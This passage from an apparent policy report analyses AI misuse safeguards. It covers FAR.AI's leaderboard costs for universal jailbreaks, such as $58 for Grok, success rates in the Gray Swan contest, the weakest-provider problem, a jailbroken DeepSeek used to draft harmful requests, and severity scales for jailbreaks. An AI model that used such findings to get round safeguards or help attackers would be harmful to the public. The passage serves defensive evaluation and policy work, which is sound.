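The cost also varies by domain. In cyber security, random search could find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 for $24, according to FAR.AI's launch announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). In biology, the expert's combinations produced ten universal jailbreaks for the previous version, Grok 4.3, but none for Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, the number of universal jailbreaks was similar or larger for Grok 4.5. The announcement overstates the result of the $58 attack by describing it as working in every domain, because the technical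 report counts a jailbreak that works in only one domain.

These figures measure how hard a model is to break with FAR.AI's own tools. An attacker without those tools might find it harder, while one who adapts to the model's answers might succeed where these fixed jailbreaks failed. Some combinations might also work even though none of the 1,000 chosen at random did. If 0.3% of all possible combinations worked, a random sample of 1,000 would miss them all about 5% of the time.

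The counts of successful jailbreaks for Grok and Gemini are probably too low. When people checked 600 of the results, the automated graders had missed about 24% of the successful jailbreaks and counted about 2% of the failures as successes. But the team did not check whether the dangerous answers were accurate, so a successful jailbreak may have helped an attacker less than it appeared to.

FAR.AI's standard fills part of the gap in measured performance because it tests every company in nearly the same way. It is less informative about defence in depth. Timm and colleagues recommend several layers, including monitors that read a model's private reasoning, but a model could pass because one excellent classifier blocked everything. A pass would then not show whether any other layer would work if a new jailbreak defeated that classifier.

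### Choosing the weakest provider

An attacker whom Anthropic refuses can try another company. If several models are capable enough for the task, the cost that matters is the lowest one:

$$
C_{\text{attacker}}=\min(C_1,C_2,\dots,C_n)
$$

By FAR.AI's figures, breaking Grok cost $58, so raising the cost of breaking Fable 5 from $14,000 to $28,000 would have made no difference to an attacker for whom Grok was good enough.

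The same is true of miss rates. Suppose three providers each stop 99% of attackers and a fourth stops half. If the outcomes are independent, an attacker who tries all four has about a 51% chance of success. If the first three improve to 99.9%, the chance falls only to about 50%, and adding more layers at those three cannot reduce it below 50%.

FAR.AI also found a model with much weaker safeguards than the four on its leaderboard. In May 2026, low-skill attacks got past the safeguards of China's DeepSeek-V4-Pro 98% to 100% of the time in every domain tested, according to *Security Stress Test* (2026). A public jailbreak for the previous version still worked unchanged. Timm and colleagues later used a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro to help write the harmful requests for the leaderboard, an example of turning to a model that will comply.

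More recent results use a different measure but also vary widely. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, gives the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards. For OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, it was 1.4% on chemical weapons and 2.9% on biological weapons. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, it was 5.7% and 6.2%. In a public contest in November 2026, the rate ranged from 0.3% for the hardest model to break to 11.4% for the easiest. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 230 attempts for an even chance of breaking the hardest model and about 6 for the easiest.

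Strong safeguards still matter when the best-protected model is also the most capable, because attackers can't get the same capability from another model until a competitor catches up.

Physical protection engineers address a similar problem by judging a site on its weakest path. But a nuclear site has one operator, who controls every path and can strengthen the weakest, whereas an AI developer cannot improve a competitor's classifier. The clauses that let Google and OpenAI take a rival's weaker protections into account may make the problem worse.

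A common minimum would address this. FAR.AI suggests that governments require its standard when they buy AI services, use it to decide which models to test most closely, and refer to it in international agreements. Procurement rules would mainly influence companies that want government customers. A legal minimum could cover every hosted service in a country's market, but neither approach would control copies of an open-weight model.

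Developers could also warn one another about attackers. Sharing the identities of banned users would make it harder for them to resume their attacks on another service, but a mistaken ban could then exclude an innocent biologist from every major service. Developers could share jailbreak techniques with much less risk to privacy.

### Objections to the comparison

There are good reasons to doubt that AI developers can follow nuclear or chemical practice. They have few records of real misuse to calculate failure rates from, their products change every few months, and they face attackers who learn.

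Physical protection offers a partial solution to the problem of estimating failure rates. Its engineers also lack records of real attacks, so they test their defences with mock ones. An AI developer can do this far more cheaply, because a failed test does not damage anything. Gray Swan's contest in November collected 5.7 million attempts in 12 days, more than any nuclear site could get from exercises with guards.

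A developer that wants to know how its safeguards perform against experts needs such data from experts, rather than an average across all the contest's participants. Only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants, or 26%, broke any model. The average success rate was 2.8% per attempt, and at that rate 100 independent attempts would give a 94% chance of at least one success. Most participants must therefore have made few attempts or been much less skilled than the average rate suggests.

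Developers cannot use tests to estimate how many people will attempt a biological attack next year. They can measure the delay their safeguards cause, or compare one version with another, but their estimates of total annual risk will depend on expert judgement. Misuse has no credible equivalent of nuclear figures such as one core melt in 100,000 years.

Frequent model releases are a serious problem for slow tests. FAR.AI began testing the latest public models in the week of 29 June 2026, and two weeks later three of the four companies had newer models to test. AI developers can recheck their layers with automated tests before every release, as chemical engineers do after changing a plant. But they cannot repeat months of expert red-teaming that often, so a safety case based on that work may describe a model that customers no longer use.

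Computer security offers the closest comparison for defending against attackers who learn. Its specialists have spent two decades rating flaws in software that changes constantly and faces determined attackers. They usually use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* considers what AI developers could learn from CVSS and two related systems. One estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw soon, and the other helps an organisation decide how urgently to act.

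When Anthropic restored Fable 5, it published an early draft of a severity scale for jailbreaks that it had developed with outside partners. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed a similar scale for the industry. The Forum's scale grades a jailbreak by how much capability it gives an attacker, how widely it works and how easy it is to use (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy*). A jailbreak that gets one mildly harmful answer after a week of expert work would rate low, while a universal jailbreak that anyone could copy would rate high.

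A common scale would help companies decide what to repair first and help regulators compare incidents. It could also settle some disputes between companies and researchers. Gleave complains in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that developers contest the severity of the jailbreaks researchers report, set their own deadlines for updates and do not guarantee they will act. Gleave leads FAR.AI, so this is a tester's side of the dispute, but FAR.AI also tests models for many developers before release and has better access to them than most researchers.

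Jailbreaks are harder to repair than ordinary software flaws. A software patch usually removes the mistake itself, whereas a classifier update blocks a known technique and some variations. FAR.AI's 67 techniques alone can form more than 100 million combinations. A severity score also does not measure how many similar jailbreaks remain. Computer security is therefore a better model for reporting and ranking weaknesses than for proving that none are left.

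These differences do not excuse the gap in independence. A developer can check whether two classifiers share training data, and test what still works when one of them fails, without any accident records. Such checks matter more when there is an adversary, because someone who discovers a shared weakness can exploit it deliberately and repeatedly.

### Borrowing from established risk management

Several researchers have tried to adapt methods from older industries, as Stelling and colleagues did when they scored company frameworks. Ziosi and colleagues describe another method, in which researchers break an AI-assisted attack into steps, estimate the chance of success at each step without AI, and then use test results and expert judgement to estimate how much a model changes those chances. Its developers have applied it to nine kinds of cyber attack.

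Suppose, with invented numbers, that criminals try to extort 1,000 small companies a year. They trick an employee in 10% of cases, their malicious software works in 20% of those, and 30% of the affected companies pay. The criminals succeed 6 times. If AI helps them reach 1,500 companies, trick employees in 15% of cases and write software that works 25% of the time, and 30% of affected companies still pay, they succeed about 17 times. Each change is modest, but together they nearly triple the harm. We can also use the calculation to find steps where a defence would help. For example, better backups would reduce the share of companies that pay.

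Established safety standards also rank mitigations by how reliable they are likely to be. Designers should first make a product inherently safer, then add guards, and rely on warnings and instructions last. By this ranking, a model that never learned a dangerous skill is preferable to one that has the skill but is behind a classifier. Ziosi and colleagues find that this ranking transfers only partly to AI. Data filtering may be able to keep complex scientific knowledge out of a model, but it works less well against simpler tendencies such as toxic language.

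The review by Ziosi and colleagues sorts unsolved problems into three kinds: those where researchers disagree about the science, those where AI fits poorly with established risk management, and those where companies have not adopted a practice that experts already agree on. The table lists some of the problems that most directly affect safeguards against misuse.

| Open problem | Kind of problem |
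|---|---|
| Making unlearning and similar protections last | No scientific consensus |
| Giving outside assessors deep access without exposing secrets or enabling misuse | No scientific consensus |
| Deciding when a safety case is suitable | Poor fit with established methods |
| Using partial or negative evidence about a model's robustness | Poor fit with established methods |
| Combining different risks into one release decision | Poor fit with established methods |
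| Applying limits on acceptable risk consistently across companies | Failure to adopt agreed practice |
| Keeping outside assessors independent | Failure to adopt agreed practice |
| Linking incident reports to corrective action | Failure to adopt agreed practice |

Solving the last three problems requires no new science. A government could require developers to use a common format for stating acceptable risk, or assign auditors itself, without waiting for a better classifier or a reliable estimate of how many people want to make a biological weapon.

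Combining risks is harder. Older industries sometimes accept one risk if a company reduces another by at least as much. An AI developer might argue that a model prevents more cyber attacks than it enables because defenders use it to repair software. That argument is at least testable within cyber security. It is much weaker if the developer uses the same benefit to offset a small chance of a pandemic, because different people may suffer the two harms and there is no agreed way to compare them.

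Experts disagree about safety cases for a related reason. Engineers developed the method for mature systems whose hazards they largely understood. Ziosi and colleagues warn that a safety case cannot rule out unknown risks and may create false confidence in a technology that changes so fast. A detailed case for one route to harm, such as the example by Clymer and colleagues, is less open to this criticism than a claim that a whole model is safe. It still depends on experts having chosen the right route, so its reviewers should include people who did not help write the threat model.
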